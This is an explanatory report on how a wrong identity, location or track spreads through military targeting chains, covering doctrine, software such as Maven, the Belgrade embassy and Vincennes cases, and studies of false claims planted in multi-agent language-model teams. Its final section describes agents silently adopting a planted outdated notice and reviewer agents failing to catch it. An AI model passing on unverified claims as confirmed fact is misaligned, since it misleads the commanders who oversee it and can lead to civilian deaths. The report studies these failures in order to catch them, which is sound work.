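# How one early misidentification passes through an automated targeting chain, and where it can be caught

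## What a targeting chain does and what each step hands to the next

A targeting chain is the series of steps an armed force takes to get from a first detection, or an entry in a database, to an approved strike. For most of its history, analysts, planners and lawyers did all of this work by hand. Software now does a growing share of it, including language-model agents, which are programs that receive a task and some tools, act in several steps and pass their output to a person or another agent. The later steps all depend on the identity claim, a statement made near the start that a given person, building or moving object is a particular thing of military interest. If that claim is false, or if the location or the track (the series of sightings joined into one moving object's path) is wrong, the chain carries an upstream error. The weapon can then go to the wrong place even if every later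 step works as designed.

Armed forces keep their target lists secret, but much of the procedure is public. The Joint Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets out how American forces should build and check a target file, and NATO has published its joint targeting doctrine.

### The steps in public doctrine

Both documents describe a cycle that begins with a commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the damage, but they divide the middle differently. To trace an error, this report divides the process from first record to approved strike into eight steps.

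| Step | Receives | Adds | Takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record or detection | Sensor data, reports or an older file | An entry for one distinct person, object or place | That the entry still matches the world |
| Identification | The entry | A function: depot, radar site, commander | That the reports behind the entry concern the same thing |
| Location | The named thing | Coordinates, later an exact aimpoint | The function |
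| Vetting | The file so far | The intelligence agencies' judgement of it | That their own holdings are current |
| Validation | A vetted candidate | A finding that a strike serves the aim and is lawful | The function and the location |
| Choice of means | A validated target | A weapon, a way to deliver it, an estimate of civilian harm | The function, and with it who is likely to be inside |
| Order | A target and a means | Units, times, routes, call signs | Everything above |
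| Approval | The file and the draft order | A commander's decision | That the earlier checks looked at the world as well as the file |

NATO expects an entry to have an identification, location, function, significance and description before it goes further. Function matters most here because it is where a building is recorded as a depot. American analysts keep these facts in the Modernized Integrated Database, a shared store of military intelligence records. According to the Joint Staff, only designated organisations may change the database's records of installations and military units, while whoever creates a record about an individual or a piece of equipment owns it and must keep it up to date.

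NATO defines "positive identification" as recognizing a target, by observing and analysing its characteristics, with reasonable certainty about both what it does and where it is. An analyst can establish one without the other, for example by locating the corner of a roof to within a metre without learning anything about what people keep in the building.

Vetting checks whether the intelligence is right. The Joint Staff routinely sends the request to four agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (imagery and maps) and the National Security Agency (intercepted signals). They examine nine elements of the file, including the target's name, location, function code, significance and sourcing. Each agency then concurs, concurs with comments, does not concur, or abstains. The abstention rule is the most relevant to upstream errors. An agency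 that has no intelligence with which to check the claim must abstain and record that it has none, and this also applies to specialised agencies without original reporting of their own. If agencies follow this rule, a vote to concur means that someone compared the claim with material outside the file, though both may still come from the same source.

The timetable for vetting is ten working days for a routine batch of about twenty candidates and 48 hours for urgent requests. Commanders may skip vetting, though the Joint Staff advises against it.

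Operations staff and lawyers handle validation. They ask whether striking the candidate would serve the commander's objectives, and whether the law of war and the rules of engagement allow it. The Joint Staff does not call the candidate a target until a designated authority has agreed. Vetting checks whether the candidate's stated function is accurate, and the lawyers work from that answer. NATO's definition of validation also covers the accuracy and credibility of the sources, so officers on an alliance validation board have at least a formal reason to ask where the word "depot" came from.

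The legal assessment of a target depends heavily on the facts about it. NATO lists ammunition depots, along with submarines and fighter aircraft, among the things that will almost always be military targets. It also tells commanders to presume civilian use when they doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action. But that presumption applies only when there is doubt, and a lawyer who reads "ammunition depot" in a vetted file has no obvious reason to doubt it.

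A target that has passed these checks keeps its status for some time. The Joint Staff calls for fresh vetting when somebody observes a significant change in what the target does, so a change that nobody notices doesn't trigger it. Each command also sets a limit on the age of the supporting intelligence, and a target whose intelligence is older than that should come off the list and go through vetting and validation again. Lists attached to standing war plans need a review at least every three years, and a building's use can change in that time.

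Planners then work out how to strike, matching a weapon to the parts of the target that matter and estimating the likely harm to civilians. They assume different people are inside a depot than inside a shop full of customers, so getting the building's function wrong can make the estimate wrong. The next step is the order to strike. For air strikes, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a 72-hour planning cycle that ends in the air tasking order, which assigns the day's missions, refuelling, call signs and radio frequencies.

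The commander first approves a prioritised list, which in NATO doctrine serves as a formal order to the subordinate commands. Later, a commander with what NATO calls target engagement authority approves the engagement itself. Staff can draft an order before that decision and send it to the commander with the request for approval.

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which is planned in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or become urgent during the current day's operations. The staff go through much the same steps in less time, often with less information on file.

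### What software now does in these steps

The main American system is Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data-analysis company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone footage. A Pentagon official puts the number of users at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), up from about 20,000 in May 2025. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding (The News International, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*).

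The clearest public description of how Maven works is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Maven puts feeds from many sources (179 in one command's version in 2024) on a single map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box, and people review the labels. In the same interface, a user can select a marked object, compare the aircraft or other assets that could strike it by distance, fuel and time, order the strike and watch the result.

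Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to run across eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Each transfer also put the detection in front of a person who might have noticed something odd about it, but there is no public study of how often that happened.

Tools based on language models were added later. CSIS, working partly from unpublished Palantir documents, lists three: Maven Threads, for analysing documents that users upload; Maven Agent Studio, which provides assistants equipped with an organisation's own information; and Maven Logic, for building functions that run on a language model. These tools ran on Anthropic's Claude until the Pentagon fell out with the company in 2026, and CSIS found it unclear which models would replace it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare,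 2026) reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the software can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Further down the chain, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that Maven sends target information and fire orders to artillery units after a human approves them. They also describe a proposed system, not yet built, that would draft the air tasking order and its annexes.

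Most public evidence about automated targeting chains concerns their speed. An Army corps used roughly twenty people to match the output of a targeting cell that had more than two thousand in 2003, and CSIS credits Maven with helping American forces strike over 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. CSIS also says that the speed does not reduce analytical rigour. That may be true, but none of its figures measures how often identifications are wrong.

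The number of targets also matters for vetting. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Joint Staff recommends vetting about twenty candidates per session. This difference does not show that anyone skipped a step, because planners may have prepared many of the targets years earlier, but in that case some of the vetting was also years old.

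On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced another system, Agent Network, in a press release titled *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The US regional commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners in the project. Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company whose software coordinates AI systems, also take part. The Department of War (DOW), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision".

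Read literally, that sentence establishes who makes the final choice, but not who or what identified the proposed targets. A commander who picks the second of three options has selected a target in the ordinary sense, but may still have relied on software to identify the building as a depot.

How the agents connect is not public. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials want a common network in place of separate tools for each unit, starting with decision-making and "predictive targeting". Outsiders cannot tell how far a false entry would travel, because neither account explains whether one agent works from another's conclusions or goes back to the original reports, whether several agents run on the same underlying model, or where a person reads what passes between them.

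Insiders may not find it easy either. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a Pentagon intelligence security official from outside the programme acknowledged that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. The official was speaking of agent systems across the department.

### An invented depot

Since the real arrangement is unknown, an invented one has to do. Nothing public shows that any system in use looks like this.

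A long, low building with a fence and a loading bay stands at the edge of a town. An army kept ammunition there, and twelve years ago an analyst entered the building in a database as an ammunition depot. The army has since moved out and a food wholesaler has moved in, but nobody has changed the record. Lorries come and go as before, and on Fridays people from the town queue at the bay to buy flour and oil.

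A planner asks for the supply sites of an enemy brigade in the district. The first agent finds the building's record in the database and lists the building as a candidate target, identified as an ammunition depot. The second agent takes that entry, locates the building in a recent satellite image, matches its outline to the one on file and returns exact coordinates. A third agent uses these to draft the target package, the file that presents the claims about a target (identity, location, purpose, expected effects) to those who decide. The package includes a paragraph on how losing the ammunition would slow the brigade. A fourth agent turns the package into a draft order and a one-page request for approval, which a commander opens.

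Apart from the first agent's adoption of the record, the work is sound. The building is where the second agent placed it, and if it did hold the brigade's ammunition, losing it would slow the brigade. The false part is a single word, and after the first agent no other agent had the task of examining it. People might vet and validate the target before the fourth agent starts. What their work is worth depends on whether they look for intelligence of their own or read the package, which is complete and hangs together well. (The real case nearest to this is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.)

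### Accumulated error and inherited error

Mistakes pile up in a long process, but that is a separate problem from the one in the depot example, and simple arithmetic shows why.

Suppose that each of eight steps comes out right 95% of the time, and that a slip in one has nothing to do with a slip in another. The chance that all eight are right is the product of the eight chances:

0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

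About a third of the files contain at least one mistake. To bring the whole chain back up to 95%, each step would have to reach roughly 99.4%. Automation may well reduce this accumulated error. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that direct links between systems remove slow and error-prone retyping, and that a single shared store of data would eliminate the mismatched spreadsheets that staffs now pass around, which can lead to civilian harm or friendly fire.

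Suppose instead that the first step is wrong 5% of the time and the other seven do their own tasks perfectly. The chain is then right 95% of the time. In a thousand files, fifty name the wrong thing, and this inherited error passes through every later step. Better measuring, drafting or transmission would not reduce it, because those steps are already perfect. Only better work at the first step, or a later check of the identity claim against evidence from outside the record, would reduce it.

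The 66% and 95% figures count different things, so comparing them doesn't by itself show that accumulation is the greater danger. Many of the slips in the first calculation are visible, such as a missing radio frequency, a fuel plan that does not add up, or coordinates that fall in the sea, and someone later in the chain notices them. In the fifty wrong files there may be nothing to notice, because every page starts from the same false premise and so agrees with the others. If the chain is run a second time, random slips will mostly occur in new places, but the wholesaler's building, looked up in the same database, will again be identified as an ammunition depot.

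## Finding where a wrong identity, location or track enters

Investigators cannot explain every case of accidental civilian harm, so it is hard to say how much comes from misidentification. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999), then the US deputy defense secretary, counted 30 instances of unintended damage from that year's air campaign against Yugoslavia. In ten, the weapon damaged the right target but also killed civilians. Mechanical faults caused two, and people identifying the wrong target caused three. Another was the bombing of the Chinese embassy, which planners had mistaken for a different building. The Pentagon did not yet know whether a person or a machine had failed in the other fourteen. Misidentification therefore caused at least 4 of the 30 (13%), and 18 (60%) if it caused all the unexplained cases.

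Hamre also called the embassy the only misidentification during target development among more than 900 targets. That rate, about one in 900, is best read as a minimum because it only covers mistakes that came to light. China's government protested when its embassy was bombed, but the tenants of an ordinary office block might have had no way to get the mistake onto the Pentagon's records, and an analyst checking for damage would have found a destroyed building, as expected.

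*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) uses the military's own casualty files to describe flawed intelligence and faulty targeting in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. In July 2016, American special operations forces bombed what they took for three Islamic State "staging areas" near Tokhar, in northern Syria, and reported 85 fighters killed. Khan found that they had hit houses. *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*, a WNYC radio interview with Khan, includes smaller examples, such as an elderly woman identified as an "adult male" and a child mistaken for a heavy object being dragged into a building. Khan named confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already expects, as the leading reason for such errors.

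*Mistakes in War* (2024) separates misidentification from other errors in American counterterrorism strikes, such as when attackers fail to notice civilians near a genuine target or a civilian enters the area after the weapon is released. Those other errors arise at the target, shortly before or during the strike. A misidentification can begin years earlier, when someone matches a name or function to a record, derives a location from that record, or follows a moving object from one sighting to the next.

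### Identity: matching records

Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records, names or detections refer to the same real person or thing. An analyst does this when deciding whether a name heard on an intercepted call belongs to the man in a file, and so does an agent that searches a database for a brigade's supply sites. Statisticians call the task record linkage when it concerns records.

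In *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the method that much matching software still uses. The software compares two records field by field, using two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. It is below 1 because clerks misspell names and people move house. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records describe different people. It is above 0 because strangers share names and birthdays.

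The ratio m/u is a likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more probable the agreement is if the records belong together than if they don't. Its logarithm to base 2 is the match weight. The software can then add the fields' weights instead of multiplying their ratios. When a field disagrees, the weight is the logarithm of (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally negative.

Suppose an analyst has a man's family name, year of birth and home town, and searches a register of a million adults. The probabilities here are invented.

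| Field | m (same person) | u (different people) | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family name | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| Year of birth | 0.90 | 0.02 | +5.5 | −3.3 |
| Home town | 0.80 | 0.01 | +6.3 | −2.3 |

A record that agrees on all three fields scores 21.7. If the home town differs, the score falls to 13.1.

Fellegi and Sunter then set two thresholds. The software links pairs that score above the upper one and rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and a clerk reviews those in between. The thresholds depend on how many false links and missed links the user will accept. Clerical review takes time, so an organisation in a hurry has a reason to narrow the band between the thresholds. If it sets both to the same value, no clerk reviews any pairs.

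A score of 21.7 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.4 million. If the man appears once in the register, the odds that any given record is his are about one to a million before the comparison. This score raises them to 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. Nearly a quarter of such matches would be wrong, even with the method working as designed.

A simpler count makes the same point. Suppose the register holds one true record among a million, and the software wrongly accepts a stranger's record only once in 100,000 comparisons:

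999,999 × 1/100,000 ≈ 10

Even if the software never misses the right man, it returns about eleven records, only one of which is his. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the software rejects 99.999% of strangers, yet a record picked from its results would be wrong about ten times in eleven. To get ten true matches for every false one, the chance of a false match would have to fall to one in ten million. If the man isn't in the register, the software still returns about ten other people's records.

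This error is easy to see in a list of eleven names, but not if the software passes on only the highest-scoring name. An examiner therefore needs to know how many records the software searched, how many passed the threshold and how close the second-highest score was. Without those figures, the score for a single name is little help in judging whether he is the right man.

Adding the weights can also mislead, because it assumes that, among strangers, agreement on one field is unrelated to agreement on another. But families often stay in one place. Suppose the chance that a stranger from the man's home town shares his family name is 0.05, instead of the national 0.001. Once the town agrees, the name should add only 4.2 to the total instead of 9.9. About ten strangers in the register would then agree with him on all three fields, and the probability that a full match is the right man would drop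 from 77% to about 6%. The software, still using the national figure for the name, would report the same total of 21.7. To find this error, an examiner has to check which population the values of u came from.

#### How merging joins strangers

Matching software usually then merges the records it has linked. If it links A to B and B to C as the same person, it puts all three into one profile. This is sound only if every link is certain. Suppose A is a delivery driver's file, B is a subscriber record for a telephone he once shared with a cousin, and C is a report on a militia quartermaster who has the cousin's name. A and B match on the telephone number, and B and C match on the name, but A and C may have nothing in common, and the software may never have compared them directly.

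If one wrong link joins a group of 40 records to a group of 60, the database treats 40 × 60 = 2,400 new pairs of records as belonging to the same person. The merged profile also looks better supported than either original because it has more sources, more places and a longer history, so an analyst who counts sources may trust it more.

A false merge often leaves contradictions, such as two dates of birth, or the same man recorded in two distant towns on one afternoon. It may also leave two dense groups of records joined by a single record. An investigator can see that pattern only if the database has kept the original records and the reason for each link. Some systems keep a single profile and discard the conflicting values, which removes the best evidence of the error.

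#### Records that stop being true

A record can also start out correct and become false later, as with the records for the invented depot and the school at Minab. Better matching would not help in these cases, because the software has found the right record for the right building.

If 3% of the buildings in a town change use each year, an analyst who pulls a hundred twelve-year-old entries should expect about 31 of the buildings to have changed use at least once (1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 0.31). The 3% is invented, and the real rate must vary a great deal between, for example, an oil refinery and a rented warehouse. War probably raises it, since armies move out of places they expect the enemy to bomb.

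An examiner can spot a stale record by its dates if the file records provenance, meaning the source and date of each statement. A database may show that someone edited an entry last month, even though the edit only improved the coordinates and the label "depot" comes from a report written twelve years ago. The examiner should look for the date when someone last observed the site's function, rather than the date of the last edit.

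### Location: the right coordinates for the wrong building

An accuracy figure such as "within three metres" covers only the measurement of a position and does not establish what the building there is. Averaging several positions does not correct a choice of the wrong building if they all come from one reading of one address. The later section on counting evidence returns to this problem.

The best-documented case is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999. The main account is *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999), the CIA director's testimony to the House intelligence committee.

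#### From an address to a position

In March 1999, CIA officers began to consider the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement (FDSP), which bought equipment for the Yugoslav military, as a target. The campaign had lasted longer than its planners hoped, and the command was asking for more targets. The CIA did not normally assemble a complete target package with coordinates by itself, and it had no written procedure for doing so.

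The officers had a street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade. A bomb guided by satellite navigation needs coordinates, so in mid-April an intelligence officer tried to find the address on two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None of the maps showed the FDSP or the new location of the Chinese embassy, which had moved across the city in 1996.

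The officer resorted to intersection and resection, techniques that the US military teaches for finding distant points on land. According to *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), the American explanation to the Chinese government, the maps clearly marked three places with known street addresses about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the Serbian Socialist Party's headquarters. The officer transferred their house numbers to Bulevar Umetnosti along parallel lines drawn through the three addresses.

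This works only if parallel streets are numbered the same way, with odd and even numbers on the same sides, and the numbering continues when a street changes its name. Pickering acknowledged that several of these assumptions were wrong. The lines led to the Chinese embassy, which stood on a small side street. The real FDSP headquarters was about 300 metres away.

Up to this point, the mistake was a poor estimate that could have carried a warning. The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings, but according to Tenet, nobody at any of them explained or questioned how the officer had found the building. The package went out with no warning about the location, so nothing marked the coordinates as a guess based on the numbering of other streets.

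#### Why the reviews missed it

The package went to military staffs in the United States and Europe in late April. Reviewers there asked whether the FDSP was a lawful and useful target, how to attack it and what else the bombs might damage. They did some of this work carefully. Hamre told the same hearing that they had noticed a nearby athletic facility, which was one reason for attacking at midnight, when it would be empty.

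Reviewers at the US European Command also checked the coordinates. They compared the figures on the target data sheet with those an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (now the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency) had entered in a database. Tenet called this process circular. The figures would match whether or not the building was the FDSP, so a match had a likelihood ratio of 1. The check could reveal a typing error, but it provided no evidence about which organisation occupied the building.

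The reviewers then searched for protected buildings near the coordinates. This was a different kind of check, because a list of embassies could have shown that the package was wrong. But every database that included the Chinese embassy still listed it at its old site, about four miles away. Pickering explained that the target databases and the "no-hit" list of forbidden buildings "were not independently constructed", so the same outdated entry appeared in both. Satellite images showed no flags or seals, but this was weak evidence because an embassy in an office building looks much like any other office building from above.

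Tenet testified that the databases would have exposed the mistake if they had held the embassy's new address. He was probably right, but only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy. If the officer's lines had led to an insurance company, even a perfect list of embassies, hospitals, schools and places of worship would not have revealed the error, because a no-strike list can show that a building is protected but not that the FDSP works there.

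Evidence existed that could have settled the question. The embassy's address was in the telephone book and the diplomatic list, and a 1997 intelligence report gave it correctly, but nobody had copied it into the database. American officials had visited the new building, but none of the people who knew it took part in the review, because nobody was looking for the Chinese embassy. Asked how this could happen, Tenet said that everybody had assumed someone else would validate the location, and that he would have approved the package too if it had reached his desk.

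A CIA officer who did not work on targeting learned of the nomination by chance and doubted it, because he remembered reading some years before that the FDSP was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target, and that evening he found information that supported his memory. He then left for training without passing it on, unaware that the building was on the strike list. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the attack was due that night. He called Naples again and reached a different officer, who told him that the aircraft was already on its way. The staff in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate FDSP target.

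A B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs, which hit the building the crew had aimed at. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 embassy staff.

#### What the file lacked

The Belgrade file did not state how the analyst had located the target, and this omission was the trace that the error left. Hamre testified that senior officers would have questioned the position if the file had stated the method. He suggested that target files should describe how the analyst located the target, with a higher standard for city offices than for large, distinctive sites. An image of an oil refinery helps to confirm the site's function, but an image of an office block doesn't show which organisation is inside. An examiner should therefore check what connects the organisation with the building, which in the Belgrade file was lines on a map, and look for a source such as a visit or a dated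 photograph of the entrance.

The databases were a known weakness. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that Tenet listed their upkeep among his main concerns in a secret paper in March 1999, two months before the bombing. In public, officials first stressed the map. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, held three days after the strike, one official described the 1997 map as the principal one in use. Tenet later objected that criticism of the map was overstated, because any city map soon goes out of date and a map is only as good as the data behind it.

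Nearly all of this comes from the government that dropped the bombs, which had a strong interest in showing that the bombing was a mistake. China did not accept the explanation, and Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* called it "goofy". The House committee's staff reviewed the original targeting documents and interviewed the officers on both ends of the telephone calls, so the account has some support from outside the agencies, though not from outside the American government. The official versions also differ in places, as when Pickering placed the officer's doubts early in the process and Tenet placed them very late.

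### Track: following the wrong object

A moving target, unlike a building, has to be tracked after it is identified. If someone correctly identifies a lorry at nine o'clock, that identification is useful at ten only if the lorry on the screen is still the same one.

Tracking software estimates where each object is and how it is moving. When the next radar sweep or video frame arrives, the software predicts where each object should be and searches for a detection nearby. If it finds one, it adds the detection to the object's track and updates the estimate. This matching, which engineers call track association, is easy when objects are far apart. When two similar lorries pass each other under a bridge, the software has to determine which is which as they come out. If it gets this wrong, it swaps their labels, so the lorry that someone identified as a missile carrier is now tracked as a bread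 van, and the bread van is tracked as a missile carrier.

After a swap, each track still follows a real vehicle, and its positions can be accurate to a metre, but it carries the other vehicle's identity. Positional accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the identity is right.

With two objects, it is easy to calculate how fast a label loses its value. Let q be the chance of a swap at each crossing, and assume that one crossing does not affect the next. Let pₙ be the chance that the label is right after n crossings. It is right after the next one if it was right and the software did not swap, or if it was wrong and the software swapped it back:

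pₙ₊₁ = pₙ(1 − q) + (1 − pₙ)q

Subtracting one half from both sides gives pₙ₊₁ − ½ = (1 − 2q)(pₙ − ½). Since the label starts out right, p₀ = 1, and therefore

pₙ = (1 + (1 − 2q)ⁿ) / 2

If two vehicles' labels have a 5% chance of being swapped each time the vehicles cross, the probability that a label is on the right vehicle after four crossings is (1 + 0.9⁴)/2, or about 83%. After ten crossings it is 67%, and after twenty it is 56%. It never falls below one half in this example, because some later swaps undo earlier ones, but at one half the label is no better than a guess between the two vehicles. In a yard with ten similar lorries that keep passing one another, the probability would drift towards one in ten.

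The value of q depends on how alike the objects are, how close they come and how long the camera loses sight of them. A tester can estimate it by driving vehicles of known identity past each other. An investigator reviewing a strike can replay the recording, list every crossing and gap after the last good identification, and look for sudden changes that a real vehicle could not make, such as a lorry getting two metres shorter. If somebody reads the number plate again after the last crossing, the earlier swaps no longer matter and the count starts again.

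#### Track numbers on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's officers had labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter and believed it was descending towards them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found from the ship's own tapes that the airliner had climbed steadily and was at 13,500 feet when the missiles struck.

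Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar and computers that can follow many aircraft at once and gives each a track number, which the crew use to refer to it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Captain Will Rogers asked for an update on the approaching aircraft under the number 4474. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. This was true, but by then the computer had matched the airliner with a track from the frigate USS Sides, switched to that ship's number for it, 4131, and given 4474 to a US Navy jet. The captain would therefore have received a description of the wrong aircraft even if everyone in the exchange had done their job correctly.

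The F-14 label may have come from a similar mix-up. Military ships can send a radio query to an aircraft, whose transponder replies with a code. The tapes show that the airliner replied only in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. But an operator on Vincennes saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. In his review of the investigation, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that this reply may have been a genuine one from another aircraft, which the operator attached to the airliner's track. The operator had set the equipment to listen for replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, and the listening area did not follow the selected aircraft unless the operator moved it by hand.

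The role of the track numbers is less certain than the story suggests. Crowe called the misreading of altitude the most puzzling mistake of the day and wrote that the investigators could not reconcile it with the data. One officer had reported falling altitude several times in the last half minute or so, and three others supported him, though Crowe noted that they might not have reached that view independently. *The Vicennes incident*, a later analysis of the unclassified data, examines swapped track numbers as one possible explanation. A swap would explain the answer Rogers received, but whether it also explains the reports of falling altitude depends on which aircraft the officer who made them was looking at. The tapes preserved the radar data but not the data from the display system, so the investigators could not determine what Rogers and two of his senior officers had done at their consoles.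 Investigators of a modern chain will need records of both what the sensors detected and which track each person or agent asked about.

Crowe did not think these errors decided the outcome. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of falling altitude and the decision to fire, and he considered it unlikely that this report alone determined the decision. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The standing rules labelled every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. The aircraft was also heading straight for the ship, it did not answer warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide.

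This argument has force, but Crowe took the mistakes one at a time and asked whether correcting each would have changed the decision. He did not ask what Rogers would have done if none of them had been made and his screen had shown a climbing aircraft that gave only a Mode III reply. Crowe accepted that the altitude reports could have confirmed a decision Rogers was already forming.

David Carlson, captain of Sides, about 18 nautical miles from Vincennes, saw a contact climbing gradually and giving off none of an F-14's electronic emissions. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* records his view that track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft. He judged it to be a civilian airliner before Vincennes fired. But according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed that the cruiser's Aegis radar gave its crew a better picture than his own, and he did not transmit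 his assessment.

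## Following the error through the agents' steps

The crew of USS Vincennes passed the F-14 label to one another by voice and on their displays. Language-model agents pass text, so an investigator with the message log can trace a false identification from one step to the next. Researchers have also planted errors in groups of agents and counted how many agents adopted them. None of these experiments used a military system, but they measured how errors spread, which the depot example could only illustrate.

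### How an agent takes over a claim

A language model continues the text it receives, called its context. For an agent in a chain, the context holds the operator's standing instructions, the current task, messages from other agents, and any documents or tool results. The model also draws on its training text, which covers subjects like photosynthesis at length but probably contains nothing about who rents a particular building at the edge of a particular town. The agent has only its context to rely on for that information.

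In the depot example, the second agent receives an entry labelled "ammunition depot". The label looks like any other text in the context, and nothing in it shows that the report behind it is twelve years old. The agent is instructed to locate the depot, so the task presupposes that the label is correct, and a building with the right outline completes it regardless of what is inside. The agent then reports as fact that the ammunition depot stands at these coordinates, although only the position is new information. The third agent now receives the word "depot" from both the database entry and the second agent's report. The report looks like a confirmation, even though nobody has rechecked the building's use. This is an example of inherited confirmation, in which a later step agrees with a claim only because it started from that claim.

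An agent can also adopt a claim without repeating it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts a false claim as adopted if an agent's output either states it or silently relies on it. Its test for silent reliance is whether the agent's conclusion or action would still stand if the claim were removed or reversed. An investigator can apply the same test to each step of the depot chain.

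| Agent | What it passes on | Does it stand if the building belongs to a food wholesaler? |
|---|---|---|
| Database search | An entry for an ammunition depot | No |
| Location | Exact coordinates of "the depot" | The coordinates do, the name does not |
| Target package | A paragraph on how the loss would slow the brigade | No |
| Draft order | Units, times, routes and a request for approval | The plan would work, but the reason for it is gone |

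Searching the file for "ammunition" would find only some of these dependencies. An estimate of civilian harm might not contain the word but still be based on the assumption that few people visit the building on a Friday.

Xie and colleagues also separate two kinds of error that checking software can easily confuse. A factuality error contradicts the world or the task's reference for the truth, while a faithfulness error contradicts the agent's input or has no support in it. In the depot chain, every agent after the first is faithful, since its output agrees with its input. Software that compares each agent's output with its input would therefore pass the whole file.

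### One outdated notice in six frameworks

For their main experiment, Xie and colleagues built teams of three or four agents using six frameworks, which are toolkits for setting up agents and routing messages between them. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents work in a fixed order, as in the depot example. In LangGraph and CrewAI, a coordinating agent hands out the work and collects the results. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all the agents read one shared conversation.

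The researchers put one false statement into the standing instructions of the agent that started the work. The statement was a plausible but outdated notice about a data source moving, so it is a fair stand-in for a database record that used to be true. They then counted the agents whose output used or relied on the notice, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually used the notice in every run. In LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did, with large differences between runs. The way the agents were connected mainly affected how fast the notice spread. In fixed-order teams, it passed from one agent to the next. In coordinated teams, it reached all the workers once the coordinator had used it, and in shared conversations it reached everyone within about three messages.

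Several teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but this did not reliably stop the error from spreading, possibly because of how the researchers connected the agents. The LangChain reviewer saw only what the earlier agents had produced. The CrewAI reviewer responded to the coordinator's instructions and did not read the other workers' messages directly. A reviewer in either position can spot a contradiction within the team's work but has little to compare the notice with. Unlike the agencies that vet American targets, these reviewers had no rule requiring them to abstain in that case.

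The 100% figure measures how far a false claim spreads once the first agent has accepted it, not how often agents accept doubtful claims. Xie and colleagues put the false statement in the standing instructions, where a model is most likely to accept it because developers train models to follow those instructions. They did this so that every run would start the same way and they could isolate what happened afterwards.

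In another experiment in the same paper, which comes closer to that question, the false claim arrived in an ordinary message. The agents had to analyse income data, solve multi-step mathematics problems, or look up facts to answer science questions, and the researchers did 60 runs for each combination of framework, task type and wording. When the message simply stated the claim, it affected the final result in fewer than one run in eight in nearly every combination, although the figure was 46.7% for MetaGPT's mathematics runs. When the wording made the claim seem authoritative, it corrupted the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

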